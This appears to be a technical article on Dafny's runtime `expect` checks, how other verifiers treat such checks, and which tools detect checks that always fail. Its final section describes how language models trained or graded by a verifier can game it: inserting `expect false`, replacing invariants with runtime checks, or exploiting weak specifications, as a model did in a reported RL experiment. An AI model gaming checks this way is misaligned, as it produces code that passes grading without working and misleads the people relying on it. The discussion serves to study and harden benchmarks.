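The error came from a `?` in the second method's precondition. The verifier reasoned as if this `?` gave no access to the new object, so it concluded that the content was still 0 after the call. The running program treated the `?` as giving access to everything the caller could use, and the method returned 1. The remedy is to give the running program a list of the memory locations that the called method may not use, so that the second method halts before it can change the object.

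Extensive testing of Gradual C0 had not revealed this bug. An earlier design for gradual verification tests every specification at run time, so it would have halted the program at the false postcondition.

### Verifiers that require a proof that the check cannot fail

OpenJML, a verifier for Java, treats Java's `assert` statement as something to prove. OpenJML's *Assert Statements* gives an example that computes `neg` from an integer i:

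```java
if (i > 0) { neg = -i; } else { neg = i; }
assert neg < 0;
```

OpenJML reports an error because `neg` is 0 when `i` is 0. With `neg <= 0`, the code verifies. Java ignores `assert` statements at run time unless the user turns them on, but this does not affect soundness, because OpenJML has already proved the condition and the rest of the proof does not depend on the run-time test.

That protection disappears if a programmer leaves an error unresolved. After an assertion, OpenJML assumes the condition even if it could not prove it. If an object `t` might be null, `assert t != null` causes one error, and the next line can use `t` without causing another. OpenJML also has a `check` statement, which proves a condition without assuming it afterwards, so both lines then cause errors. For a later goal Q, the formulas are:

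- assert: P ∧ (P ⇒ Q)
- check: P ∧ Q

The two statements are equivalent, so either both let the program verify or neither does. They differ only in which errors the programmer sees when P is not always true.

GNATprove treats SPARK's `pragma Assert` the way OpenJML treats `assert`. If a procedure asserts X > 0 twice in a row and the first assertion might fail, GNATprove reports only the first. AdaCore explains that a run with X ≤ 0 would stop at the first assertion, but only if the program checks its assertions at run time. A programmer who dismisses the error and compiles without these checks has in effect written an unchecked assumption.

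Programmers can get the same treatment for a method that halts the program by giving it the precondition `false`. In Dafny it could look like this:

```dafny
method Stop()
  requires false
{
  expect false, "this call should be unreachable";
}
```

The verifier accepts a call to `Stop` only if it can prove that no permitted run reaches the call. Suppose the body of `Spread` begins with `if y <= 0 { Stop(); }`. By the rule for `if`, the formula for a later goal Q is

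(y ≤ 0 ⇒ false) ∧ (0 < y ⇒ Q)

which simplifies to 0 < y ∧ Q. This is the formula for `assert 0 < y`, so `Spread` needs its precondition back. Unlike Dafny's `assert`, however, the `if` remains in the compiled program, and halts it if an unverified C# caller passes −2.

GNU's source code for `Ada.Assertions`, a standard Ada package, similarly separates proof from execution. According to its comments, the package's preconditions are for analysis only. The package switches off their runtime checks so that a failing call to its `Assert` procedure still raises the expected exception.

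### Move: the contract lists when the program stops

Move, another language for smart contracts, has an `abort` statement that stops execution with an error code. The Move Book's *Aborting Execution* explains that an abort undoes the whole transaction and that, unlike in Solidity, no code can catch it.

In the Move Prover, a function's contract can include `aborts_if` clauses, which list the conditions under which the function aborts. The prover compares these clauses with the aborts in the code. They are not runtime tests, since specifications don't run in production, as Aptos' *Move Specification Language* notes.

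The code-browsing site Rust Digger reproduces the Move Prover's own test files, several of which use this function:

```move
fun abort_at_2_or_3(x: u64) {
    if (x == 2 || x == 3) abort 1;
}
```

The prover's answer depends on the clauses and on a setting that the programmer chooses:

| Clauses in the contract | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `aborts_if x == 2 \|\| x == 3` | default | accepted |
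| `aborts_if x == 2` | default | error, because the function also aborts at 3 |
| `aborts_if x == 2` | partial | accepted |
| `aborts_if x == 4` | partial | error, because the function does not abort at 4 |
| none | strict | error, because the function can abort |

By default, a function must abort whenever one of its `aborts_if` clauses is true and must not abort otherwise. The partial setting drops the second requirement. *Module move_model::pragmas*, from Diem, the blockchain project for which Move was first developed, defines the strict setting, which treats a contract without such clauses as `aborts_if false`, a promise never to abort.

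The contract `aborts_if false` rules out arithmetic errors as well as explicit `abort` statements. In another test file on Rust Digger, a function with the body `x / y` has this contract, and the prover rejects it because `y` might be 0.

Exact lists of abort conditions take effort to prove. In OtterSec's *The Move Prover*, the contract for a function that adds two 256-bit numbers listed overflow as the only reason to abort, but the prover reported an abort that the contract did not cover. In its counterexample, the loop counter was 3,792, although each number has only four parts. When verifiers analyze a loop, they give its variables arbitrary values, so the prover needed an invariant to rule out the impossible ones.

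Programmers can also choose what an `aborts_if` clause means for callers. Diem describes one property that requires every caller to prove the condition false, so the clause works like a precondition. Another property marks the clause as an assumption instead.

### The same early check under all three treatments

Suppose the body of `Spread` begins with a test of 0 < y that halts the program if it fails. The two assignments after it also need 0 < y.

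| Treatment | Formula for the body | What the contract must include | A caller that runs `Spread(10, -2)` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume and test | 0 < y ⇒ 0 < y | nothing about y | verifies, then halts |
| Require a proof | 0 < y ∧ 0 < y | the precondition 0 < y | does not verify |
| List the failures | see below | "halts if y ≤ 0" | verifies only if its own contract lists the halt |

For an exact list of failures, let A be the condition under which the contract says that the method halts. The rule with two postconditions then gives

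(0 < y ⇒ 0 < y ∧ ¬A) ∧ (y ≤ 0 ⇒ A)

The left half means that no run that passes the test may be on the list, and the right half means that every run that fails the test must be on it. If A is y < 0, the right half is false for y = 0. If A is y ≤ 5, the left half is false for y = 3. Only y ≤ 0 satisfies both halves for every y.

If the test always fails, as in `expect false`, a verifier that assumes the condition accepts the method with no change to its contract. If the verifier requires a proof, the programmer can make the method verify only by adding a precondition that nothing satisfies, and then no reachable call to the method verifies. If the contract must list failures exactly, it has to state that the method halts on every input.

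The Move Prover's tests include such a case, which Rust Digger reproduces. The function's body is just `abort(1)`, and its contract is `aborts_if _c`, where `_c` is a boolean input. The prover rejects the contract because the function also aborts when `_c` is false.

### Proving the condition first in Dafny

Dafny programmers can require a proof for an individual check by putting an `assert` with the same condition before the `expect`. For `Spread`, this means restoring the precondition `0 < y`.

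The obligation then moves to the callers. A caller that gets y from a user or a file cannot prove that it is positive, but it can test it with an ordinary `if`:

```dafny
method Show(y: int)
{
  if 0 < y {
    var low, high := Spread(10, y);
    print low, " to ", high, "\n";
  } else {
    print "y must be positive\n";
  }
}
```

The `if` performs the same test an `expect` would. In the first branch, the verifier can prove that 0 < y because the program has just tested it, so the call verifies without an assumption. The second branch handles the other values, and `Show` returns normally for every y.

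This approach does not work if the condition is sometimes false on inputs that the method has to accept. For example, the method `Steps`, which counts the steps from n to 1 with a limit of 100, reaches its limit for n = 27. The programmer could exclude such inputs with a precondition, but callers would then have to know how many steps a number needs before asking the method to count them. It is better for the method to report that it reached the limit.

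### Returning failure as a value

The earlier version of `Half` already reported failure by returning an `Outcome<int>`, but it had no postcondition. This version adds one that describes a correct answer. `r.Success?` tests whether `r` is a success, `r.Failure?` tests whether it is a failure, and `r.value` is the result of a success.

```dafny
method Half(n: int) returns (r: Outcome<int>)
  ensures r.Success? ==> 2 * r.value == n
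{
  if n % 2 != 0 { return Failure("odd number"); }
  return Success(n / 2);
}
```

Unlike a halt at an `expect`, a failure gives control back to the caller, and the return type in the header shows that the method may fail. But this contract still has a serious gap. The following body satisfies it too:

```dafny
{
  return Failure("odd number");
}
```

This version fails for every n, even for 10. At the end of the body, `r.Success?` is false, so the verifier has to prove

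false ⇒ 2 · r.value = n

Like the formula for `Sort`, this one is always true because its left side is false. The false left side comes from the contract, which requires nothing on failure, rather than from `expect false`.

Dafny has even proved total correctness this time, since the method always returns and its postcondition always holds. The weakness is in the specification.

### Specifying when failure is allowed

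To close the gap, the contract needs a second clause:

```dafny
  ensures r.Success? ==> 2 * r.value == n
  ensures r.Failure? ==> n % 2 != 0
```

The new clause allows a failure only if n is odd. For the body that always fails, the verifier now has to prove that every n is odd, and n = 10 is a counterexample. The table compares four bodies:

| Body of `Half` | First clause only | Both clauses |
|---|---|---|
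| always returns a failure | verifies | error |
| halves multiples of 4 and fails otherwise | verifies | error |
| always returns `Success(0)` | error | error |
| halves even numbers and fails otherwise | verifies | verifies |

The first clause already makes the method fail on odd numbers, because success would mean that n is twice a whole number and therefore even. The two clauses together therefore determine exactly when `Half` succeeds, just as a complete list of `aborts_if` clauses determines when a Move function aborts. Move's partial setting leaves a gap like the one in the first contract, because a function that always aborts satisfies any partial list.

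Callers also benefit. The statement `var h :- assert Half(10);` now verifies, because a failure would imply that 10 is odd. The first clause then gives 2h = 10, so the caller can prove that h is 5.

Methods that pass on failures can have equally exact contracts:

```dafny
method Quarter(n: int) returns (r: Outcome<int>)
  ensures r.Success? ==> 4 * r.value == n
  ensures r.Failure? ==> n % 4 != 0
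{
  var h :- Half(n);
  var q :- Half(h);
  return Success(q);
}
```

If the first call fails, n is odd and so not a multiple of 4. If the second fails, h is odd, so n = 2h is not a multiple of 4 either. `Quarter(12)` succeeds with the value 3. `Quarter(10)` fails at the second call, with the message "odd number". The failure is correct, but the message, which the contract does not cover, is misleading because it refers to 5, a number the caller never supplied.

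The second clause can also allow too many failures. If it allowed failure whenever n is not a multiple of 4, the second body in the table would verify. A reviewer therefore has to judge whether the permitted failures are acceptable, and copying the condition from the code doesn't help them decide.

Even an exact contract does not rule out an `expect` inside the body. The body `expect false` satisfies both clauses of `Half`, and would satisfy any other clauses too. To get the full benefit of the contract, the programmer has to return a failure instead of using `expect`, both in `Half` and in every method it calls.

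### Failures that come from outside the program

The inputs to `Half` determine whether it should fail, but the wrapper `Random'` should fail only if the external generator it calls returns a number outside the range 0 to n − 1. If the wrapper returned an `Outcome<int>`, its contract could not specify in terms of n when failure is allowed, because the same n may lead to a number in range on one call and out of range on the next. It would be hard for the contract to exclude a wrapper that always failed without calling the generator.

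One solution is to separate the external call from the decision about its result:

```dafny
method InRange(x: int, n: int) returns (r: Outcome<int>)
  ensures r.Success? ==> r.value == x && 0 <= x < n
  ensures r.Failure? ==> !(0 <= x < n)
{
  if 0 <= x < n { return Success(x); }
  return Failure("number out of range");
}
```

The caller first gets a number from the generator and then passes it to `InRange`:

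```dafny
var x := Random(6);
var d :- InRange(x, 6);
```

The external result is now an ordinary input to `InRange`, so the contract can specify exactly when the method must succeed. `InRange` must return 4 if the generator returns 4, and a failure if the generator returns 9. This doesn't prove that the generator ever produces a suitable number, but the verified code can no longer reject one.

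## Which tools detect a check that fails

Dafny's ordinary verification result doesn't show whether an `expect` can fail. Several other commands and options report weak points in a proof, but none looks specifically for failing checks.

Three methods help to compare them. `Sort` is the sorting method whose whole body is `expect false`. `Root` here is the square root method with the mistyped loop condition, which halts on every square number except 0. The third, `Next`, is supposed to return the integer after x:

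```dafny
method Next(x: int) returns (n: int)
  ensures n == x + 1
{
  var low, high := Spread(x, 3);
  expect high == x + 1;
  n := high;
}
```

`Spread(x, 3)` sets `high` to x + 3, so the check fails on every call. But the contract of `Spread` guarantees only low < x < high, which allows `high` to be x + 1, so the verifier cannot prove that the check fails.

| Tool | `Sort` | `Next` | `Root` |
|---|---|---|---|
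| `dafny audit` | no finding | no finding | no finding |
| warning for contradictory assumptions | warning | no warning | no warning |
| warning for redundant assumptions | no warning | no warning | no warning |
| `assert false` after the check | verifies, which exposes the check | error, as if runs got past | error, since some runs do get past |
| `dafny find-dead-code` | depends on where it probes | needs `Spread` inlined | no dead code |
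| one run | halts | halts | usually returns |
| text search for `expect` | found | found | found |

Dafny's documentation of these tools has no example of a failing `expect`. The entries for them are inferences from how each tool works.

### What dafny audit lists

The `dafny audit` command parses and type-checks a program, then lists places where the proof may rest on something unproved. It does not run the verifier, so it has no way to determine whether a condition is true. Dafny's user guide gives eight kinds of finding:

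- declarations marked `{:axiom}`
- declarations marked `{:verify false}`, which the verifier skips
- `{:extern}` declarations with a `requires` or `ensures` clause
- definitions that contain an `assume`
- methods marked `decreases *`
- `forall` statements without a body
- loops without a body
- declarations with an `ensures` clause and no body

The development version of the Dafny manual has the same eight entries, so the newest documentation still omits `expect`. Both versions describe the audit command as under development, so its behavior could differ from the list. A programmer can check an installed version by auditing a file that contains one `assume` and one `expect`.

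The guide recommends replacing an `assume` with a proof or, failing that, with an `expect`. If the list is complete, changing to `expect` removes the finding. The change makes the program safer, but the audit report no longer includes the condition, which is still unproved. Similarly, replacing `decreases *` with a step limit, as in `Steps`, removes the finding about termination but adds a way for the method to halt.

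The number of findings is a poor measure of how much of the program depends on untested assumptions, as the wrapper for the external random-number generator shows. The original `Random` has r < n in an `ensures` clause, so it belongs on the list. The first wrapper removes that clause and therefore the finding, but the verifier still assumes without a test that the external result is a `nat`. The corrected wrapper fixes this fault, but its `Random` should appear on the list again because it has the clause `requires n != 0`.

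The command also exits with the success code when it has findings. A team that wants its build to fail on new findings can store a report and use `--compare-report`, which makes the command fail if the new report differs from the old one.

### How Dafny works out which facts a proof used

Z3 proves a method correct by showing that no values satisfy the negated verification condition. It can also return an unsatisfiable core, a subset of the formula's parts that already contradict each other, so the proof doesn't need the rest. *Static Coverage in Deductive Software Verification* (Tomb and Joshi, 2025) describes how Boogie and Dafny use the core to find a program's proof dependencies, the statements and specifications that the proof relied on.

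Boogie gives each assertion and each assumption its own true-or-false variable, v, which works as a switch:

- wp(assert P, Q) = (v ∧ P) ∧ Q
- wp(assume P, Q) = (v ⇒ P) ⇒ Q

When every switch is set to true, these are the ordinary rules. Each setting is a separate, named part of the solver's input, so the core lists the switches that the proof needed. Boogie represents assignments as assumptions about new copies of the variables, so assignments get switches too.

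If the solver ignores the setting of an assumption's switch, it can assign v = false. Then v ⇒ P is true whatever P is, so the assumption provides no information. For an assertion, v = false makes the negated goal ¬(v ∧ P) true whatever P is, so any remaining contradiction must come from the assumptions alone.

For `Sort`, let e be the switch for the `expect` and g the switch for the postcondition. The negated formula is

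(e ⇒ false) ∧ ¬(g ∧ Post)

If e is true, the left half is false. The solver can then reach a contradiction without g, so the core can leave g out. The same proof would therefore work for any other postcondition.

For `Next`, let c be the switch for the contract of `Spread`. Leaving out the call's precondition and the switch for the last assignment, the formula is

(c ⇒ low < x < high) ∧ (e ⇒ high = x + 1) ∧ ¬(g ∧ high = x + 1)

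If e and g are both true, the second and third parts contradict each other. If the solver may choose g = false, the values x = 10, low = 9 and high = 11 satisfy all three parts. The core must therefore contain g, and the proof is not vacuous.

Dafny's guide lists `assume` statements, but not `expect` statements, among the parts that Dafny tracks. The verifier treats the two alike, so the formulas here include a switch for the `expect` as well. The result for `Sort` would be the same without that switch, because the contradiction would remain.

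### What the two warnings catch

With the option `--warn-contradictory-assumptions`, Dafny warns about each goal whose switch is missing from the core. The option has been available since version 4.4 and is off by default.

Tomb and Joshi illustrate it with a function `Find` that searches part of a sequence and has no body yet. Its contract requires the result to be an index strictly between two positions given by the caller. A caller that passes 0 and 1 can prove that an element of [42, 43] equals 45, because no integer lies between 0 and 1. With the option on, Dafny warns about that assertion and about the proof that the index is in range.

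A failing `expect` causes this warning only if its condition contradicts facts the verifier has. If the check in `Next` were `expect high == x`, it would contradict `x < high` from the contract of `Spread`, and Dafny should warn. The original check would also cause a warning if `Spread` had the stronger postcondition `high == x + y`. Whether the option finds a check that always fails therefore depends on how exact the surrounding contracts are.

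The warning also appears only if the verifier has something to prove after the check. A method with no results and no postconditions could end in `expect false` and leave the verifier nothing to prove vacuously. The warning also doesn't carry over to callers. According to Dafny's guide to optimizing verification, an assumed fact is available only until the end of the current definition. A caller of `Sort` relies on the method's contract, which is consistent, so the caller's own proof triggers no warning.

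The tool can miss even a real contradiction because Z3 does not guarantee that its core is as small as possible. If the core includes a goal's switch unnecessarily, the tool gives no warning, according to Dafny's introduction to proof dependencies.

The other option, `--warn-redundant-assumptions`, reports preconditions, `assume` statements and intermediate assertions that no proof needed. This has little to do with whether a check fails. The proofs of `Sort`, `Next` and `Root` all need their checks, so none of the three should cause a warning. But in a unit test such as `TestSpread`, the `expect` comes last and supports no later proof. If Dafny counts the `expect` as an assumption here, the option would flag a useful check.

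If `Spread` has both the precondition `0 < y` and an `expect` with the same condition, the proof needs only one of them, and the solver's core may contain either. Dafny could then report the precondition as unnecessary. If a programmer deletes it, the method still verifies, but callers no longer have to prove that `0 < y`.

Dafny can also list the code that a proof did not use, either in a text log or by highlighting it in a copy of the source. This gives a hint about late checks. In the version of `Root` that only sets r to 3, the postcondition follows from the check alone, so the assignment should appear as unused. But the hint doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. In the version with a loop, the termination proof uses `r := r + 1`, so that assignment counts as used whether the loop condition has `<` or `<=`.

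### Results on industrial Dafny code

Tomb and Joshi ran the analysis on two AWS encryption libraries, a non-public project and Dafny's standard library. They compared the time per solver query with and without the switches, and counted failed proofs.

| Code base | Proof goals | Added time (mean) | Added time (median) | Failures without switches | Failures with switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
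| AWS Encryption SDK | 2,122 | 40% | 1% | 2 | 4 |
| AWS Cryptographic Material Providers Library | 4,981 | 66% | 3% | 1 | 2 |
| Non-public project | 11,042 | 73% | −4% | 3 | 15 |
| Dafny standard library | 4,647 | 20% | 6% | 0 | 7 |

The means are much higher than the medians because a few very hard queries account for most of the extra time. Without the fastest and slowest 1% of queries, the mean increase was between 3.5% and 9%.

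The additional failures matter more to a team that wants to leave the analysis on. Tomb and Joshi also verified two of the code bases five times each, with random changes to names, ordering and the solver's random seed. The switches raised failures from 18 to 85 for the non-public project and from 13 to 42 for the standard library. Tomb and Joshi conclude that the analysis may be hard to apply to code whose proofs already break easily. A proposed option for Verus, a verifier for Rust, avoids this problem by first running the ordinary proof unchanged and using the switches only in a second query.

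The analysis produced 707 warnings. The table gives the categories for all but two, which are missing from the published breakdown for the non-public project.

| Cause of the warning | Warnings | Code bases affected |
|---|---|---|
| unnecessary precondition or `assume` | 270 | 4 |
| unnecessary intermediate assertion | 267 | 4 |
| contradiction in Dafny's own background axioms | 69 | 1 |
| impossible case in a proof or specification | 40 | 3 |
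| deliberate proof by contradiction | 31 | 3 |
| `assume false` | 17 | 2 |
| runtime test of a fact already proved | 9 | 2 |
| dead code | 2 | 1 |

The most serious discovery was the contradiction in the background axioms, which Dafny's developers have since fixed. Programmers can use the attribute `{:contradiction}` to silence a warning about a deliberate proof by contradiction. Tomb and Joshi consider all the other warnings to be about code or specifications that someone could improve.

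The 17 warnings about `assume false` are the most similar to `Sort`, and they show that the analysis finds this kind of contradiction in real code. But the breakdown has no category for `expect`, so it gives no estimate of how many failing checks these code bases contain.

### Probing with assert false

A programmer can test a single check without any special option by inserting `assert false` after it. If the assertion verifies, no run gets past the check. The weakest-precondition rules give

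wp(expect P; assert false, Q) = P ⇒ (false ∧ Q) = ¬P

so the probe verifies exactly when the verifier can prove that the condition is false.

For `Sort`, P is false, so ¬P is true and the probe verifies, which shows that the check always fails. For `Next`, the verifier would have to prove that `high` is never x + 1, but the contract of `Spread` allows that value, so Dafny reports an error at the probe even though no run ever reaches it. For `Root`, the error is correct because the check passes for n = 20 and many other inputs.

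A second probe just before the check shows whether control can reach it. In `Sort`, that probe fails to verify, so control can reach the check but not get past it. In the method `Stop`, which has the precondition `false`, both probes verify because no permitted call reaches its `expect false`. The check there only guards against unverified callers.

The conclusion depends on the program testing every assumption that comes before the probe. The probe also verifies after `assume {:axiom} false`, but the compiled program keeps running past that point.

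Some verifiers, including Boogie, Why3 and Frama-C, can insert these probes automatically, a technique called smoke testing. Tomb and Joshi tried Boogie's version on their four code bases, but it worked well enough for a meaningful comparison only on the non-public project. There it took about 30% longer than the analysis with switches and used 3.5 times as much solver effort. It produced 2,897 warnings, compared with 78 from the switches, and its warnings referred to the Boogie translation instead of the Dafny source.

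### Dafny's search for dead code

The experimental command `dafny find-dead-code` applies the same idea to basic blocks, stretches of code without branches. It shares its implementation with Dafny's test generator, for which Fedchin and colleagues insert `assert false` into the Boogie code. The user guide demonstrates the command on a function that squares an integer and returns one message if the result is negative and another if it is not. The attribute `{:testEntry}` on the function marks where the analysis starts. Dafny reports three of the four blocks as reachable and the `then` branch as "potentially unreachable", since no integer has a negative square.

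According to the guide, Dafny can misreport both live and dead code. If the solver runs out of time, Dafny may report live code as potentially unreachable. The test generator, which has the same options, has a default limit of 20 seconds per test. If the verifier cannot prove that a block is dead, Dafny reports the block as reachable. The guide therefore recommends reviewing every report.

The body of `Sort` has no branches, so the command detects the failing check only if it puts its probe after the check, at the end of the block rather than the start. The guide does not specify where the probe goes. If the method had an `if` after the `expect false`, the branches would be separate blocks, and the command should report them as potentially unreachable.

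For `Next`, even a probe after the check normally fails, because of the weak contract of `Spread`. But the test generator has an attribute, `{:testInline}`, that makes it analyze a called method's body, and the guide states that the same attributes control `find-dead-code`. With `Spread` inlined, the verifier has to prove

¬(x + 3 = x + 1)

which is true for every x. The probe would then expose the check that the contract concealed. Inlining cannot help with an external method, which has no Dafny body to analyze.

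A similar check for smart contracts already covers runs that halt inside a called function. Certora's *Rule Sanity Checks* describes an option that ignores the assertions in a specification and tests whether any run reaches the end of it. In one example, the specification deposits money, transfers it and asserts that the recipient's balance is positive. Both calls mistakenly use the same payment amount. The deposit fails if the amount is zero and the transfer fails if it is not, so no run reaches the assertion, and the option flags the specification.

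Certora's *Rule Sanity Checks (Solana)* describes the equivalent check for programs on the Solana blockchain, which accounts for implicit panics as well as stated assumptions. These checks are off by default. They would not expose a method like `Root`, because they pass if even one run reaches the end.

### Running the program

A single call is enough to reveal the failing check in `Sort` or `Next`, because both halt on every input. The programmer doesn't need to know the correct result or write a test for it. Running the code is therefore the simplest way to find a check that always fails, and it works however weak the contracts are.

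A check that fails on some inputs is a matter of luck. If it fails on a fraction q of the inputs and a programmer runs k tests with independent random inputs, the probability that all of them miss the failure is

(1 − q)^k

For q = 0.01 and k = 100, this is about 37%. The table adds the two cases of `Root` for different ranges of inputs:

| Inputs that fail | Missed by 10 tests | Missed by 100 tests | Missed by 1,000 tests |
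|---|---|---|---|
| 9% (`Root`, inputs below 100) | 39% | 0.008% | almost never |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% (`Root`, inputs below 1,000,000) | 99% | 90% | 37% |

The mistake in `Root` is the same in the first and last rows. It is easier to find among small inputs because square numbers are more common there. A programmer who tried 0, 1, 2 and so on would find it on the second test, since `Root(1)` halts.

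To reduce the chance of a miss to 5%, a programmer needs about 3/q tests, which is 299 for q = 0.01 and 2,998 for `Root` with inputs below 1,000,000. After 300 passing tests, the failure rate could still be nearly 1%. These figures assume that inputs occur in the same proportions in tests as in real use. If a check fails for only one 32-bit value, a million random tests have about a 0.02% chance of finding it, but an attacker who has read the source can supply that value on the first attempt.

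When Dafny generates a test to reach the code after an `expect`, the solver looks for inputs that satisfy the condition, because the verifier assumes it. For a method like `Root`, this favors inputs on which the check passes. For `Next`, the solver can choose any `x`, since the contract of `Spread` allows the check to pass, but the test halts when it runs the real `Spread`. Generated tests should therefore be good at exposing checks that always fail, but may be worse than random tests at exposing checks that sometimes fail.

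### Searching for the keyword

A plain text search involves no proof or execution:

```bash
grep -rnw --include='*.dfy' 'expect' .
```

The `-w` option matches only whole words, so the search skips "expected". The command finds the checks in `Sort`, `Next` and `Root`, along with every `:- expect`. It also finds the legitimate checks in `TestSpread` and `Random'`, and any comment that contains the word. The output doesn't show which checks fail.

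Searching for `expect false` gives a shorter list, but it misses `Next`, `Root` and any equivalent check such as `expect 1 == 2`. It still includes the harmless check in `Stop`.

Since version 4.1, programmers can distribute a verified Dafny library as a `.doo` file, a compressed archive. Dafny does not verify the code in it again, and a text search of the project misses that code because it covers only source files. A programmer who wants a complete list has to search the library's original source or unpack the archive first.

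The programmer can shorten the list by setting aside the unit tests and every check whose condition Dafny can prove in an `assert` placed before the check. The remaining checks need a probe, a test or a human reader.

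## Checked assumptions in verified code written by AI models

Researchers usually use the verifier to grade how well language models write verified code. A model receives a contract, writes the method body and any proof steps, and succeeds if Dafny accepts the code. The verifier's result can also serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, which trains a model to make highly rewarded answers more likely.

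An `expect` can defeat this kind of marking. The body `expect false` verifies against the contract of `Sort`, so it would get the same mark as a working sorting algorithm, although it halts with an error on every input. A programmer who needs a sorted sequence has no reason to write such a body, but training rewards a model for the mark whether or not the code sorts anything.

Dafny rejects `expect` in ghost code, so a model can't use the statement to fill in the body of a lemma.

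### What two benchmarks forbid

*DafnyBench* (Loughridge, Ahrenbach and colleagues, 2024) tests models on 782 verified Dafny programs with their loop invariants and assertions removed. A model has to put back enough of them for the program to verify again. It must leave the `requires` and `ensures` clauses unchanged, and it may not use `assume false` or the attribute `{:verify false}`, which makes Dafny skip a proof. The best model at the time, Claude 3 Opus, succeeded on about 68% of the programs with up to ten attempts at each.

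Loughridge and colleagues illustrate the rule with a binary search, which finds a number in a sorted array by repeatedly halving the range where it could be. If the body starts with `assume false`, Dafny reports no errors, but the benchmark counts the attempt as a failure. The written rule doesn't mention `expect`, so if the body started with `expect false` instead, the program would verify and the attempt would succeed under that rule. The model was given a correct search algorithm, and the added line would make that algorithm halt on every call.

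A model could also use `expect` in a way that leaves the program working. This similar binary search works on a sequence instead of an array, and two checks replace its invariants:

```dafny
method BinarySearch(s: seq<int>, x: int) returns (pos: int)
  requires forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |s| ==> s[i] <= s[j]
  ensures pos == -1 ==> x !in s
  ensures pos != -1 ==> 0 <= pos < |s| && s[pos] == x
{
  var lo, hi := 0, |s|;
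  while lo < hi
  {
    pos := (lo + hi) / 2;
    expect 0 <= pos < |s|;
    if s[pos] == x { return; }
    if s[pos] < x { lo := pos + 1; } else { hi := pos; }
  }
  expect x !in s;
  pos := -1;
}
```

The check inside the loop lets the verifier assume that `pos` is a valid index, and the check after the loop lets it assume that x is not in the sequence. Neither check fails, because the algorithm is correct, so the method returns the right answer for every sorted sequence. But the model has not proved that the algorithm is correct, which was the task. The checks also make the program much slower. If a sequence of a million elements does not contain x, the loop makes about 20 passes, and the final check then makes a million comparisons.

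In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) set models the harder task of writing the code as well as the proof. They tested nine models on 2,334 Dafny tasks, and 82% of them were solved by at least one model. The benchmark also has tasks in Verus and Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs.

A script checks each answer for known ways around the proof before the answer can count as a success. The instructions to the models forbid `assume`, `{:axiom}` and "other verification shortcuts" in Dafny. For Verus they also forbid `unimplemented!()`, a Rust macro that halts the program when it runs. But the Dafny instructions do not name `expect`, so the model has to decide whether it counts as a shortcut.

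Bursuc and colleagues also read five randomly chosen successes for each combination of language and task source, including 40 Dafny programs from eight sources. They found no cheating that the script had missed. If the 40 programs had been a simple random sample, this result would make a cheating rate above about 7% unlikely, but 7% of the solved Dafny tasks is still more than 100 programs.

### Tan's experiment with the verifier as a reward

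A gap in the rules matters more in training, because the model makes thousands of attempts and training favors whatever scores well. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, an MIT thesis, trained a small language model on 618 programming problems in Dafny and used another 265 to measure progress. Each answer earned one of three rewards:

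| Result | Reward |
|---|---|
| compiles, verifies and passes the check for cheating | 1 |
| compiles and passes the check for cheating, but does not verify | 0.1 |
| anything else | 0 |

The check for cheating compared the `requires` and `ensures` clauses with the originals and looked for `assume false` and `{:verify false}`. The reward did not depend on running the program, so a program containing `expect false` would earn the full reward of 1.

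The training method compares eight attempts at the same problem. It gives each attempt a score called the advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose seven attempts at `Sort` compile but don't verify, and the eighth is `expect false`. The average reward is about 0.21 and the standard deviation about 0.30. The halting program gets an advantage of about 2.6, while the other seven get about −0.4, even if one of them is a correct algorithm that is missing only one invariant.

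The trick could have an effect even if it were rare. If the model tried it in one attempt out of 1,000, eight attempts at each of 618 problems would produce about five examples in each pass through the training set.

In the actual experiment, the average reward on the 265 test problems rose from 2.2% to 58.1% of the maximum. It then fell to 53.9%, while the reward on the training problems kept rising. These figures are not the shares of programs that verified, because a program that only compiles also earns 0.1. If a share v of the programs verifies and all the others compile, then

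v + 0.1 · (1 − v) = 0.581

which gives v = 0.534. At the peak, then, between 53% and 58% of the programs verified.

Tan looked at the model's answers to five of the test problems to find out what it had learned. Many answers were very short. In a problem about packing cowbells, the postcondition required only a non-negative result, so the model returned 0. In a problem about the area of a farm, the contract used a function that computes the answer, and the model called that function.

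These answers exploit weak or revealing specifications rather than `expect`. Both methods return normally and satisfy their contracts. Defining the correct number of cowbells in the postcondition would make `result := 0` fail verification, but `expect false` would pass with any postcondition.

Tan next used a stronger model to rate the specifications of all 2,334 Dafny tasks in the vericoding benchmark, and only 1,149 tasks passed. When Tan repeated the training on those tasks, the average test reward rose from 0.3% to 24.7% and then fell to 9.7%, which suggests that the easy specifications had accounted for much of the earlier gain.

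A later experiment used a larger model and gave it up to four attempts at each problem, with Dafny's error messages after each failure. The reward for success shrank by a quarter with every extra attempt. An answer that changed the specification or bypassed verification received a reward of −0.5. The share of test problems that the model solved within four attempts rose from 5.4% to 31.1%. Because the model, the reward and the number of attempts all changed, the experiment doesn't show how much the penalty contributed.

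The penalty makes a detected trick score lower than an honest failure, which earns up to 0.1, but it doesn't apply to tricks the detector misses. Tan lists `assume` statements and `{:verify false}` as forbidden, but not `expect`, so a program that uses `expect` could still earn 1 on the first attempt.

### AxDafny and the results of running verified programs

*AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model writes Dafny code, gets feedback from the verifier and tries again. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the system verified 725 of the 782 DafnyBench programs (92.7%).

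AxDafny forbids more constructs than the earlier benchmarks. A text filter rejects `assume`, `{:axiom}`, `{:verify false}` and `{:extern}`. A language model then checks the program for other kinds of cheating, such as rewriting a predicate so that it is always true. The filter as described would accept `expect false`, but the language model might detect it.

Breen and colleagues also translated 250 programming-contest problems into Dafny. AxDafny verified solutions to 141 of them. For the easy and medium problems, the researchers compiled the verified solutions to Python and ran the contest's original tests:

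| Difficulty | Problems | Verified | Passed the tests | Ran out of time | Ran out of memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 100 | 75 | 32 | 39 | 4 |
| Medium | 100 | 52 | 6 | 44 | 2 |

Only 38 of the 127 verified programs (30%) passed. The other 89 exceeded a limit on time or memory, and Breen and colleagues report no wrong answers. They give two reasons for the failures. The contracts specify the correct result but not how quickly the program must find it, so a model can choose a slow algorithm that is easier to verify. The Python code that Dafny produces can also be slow, especially when it uses sets and maps.

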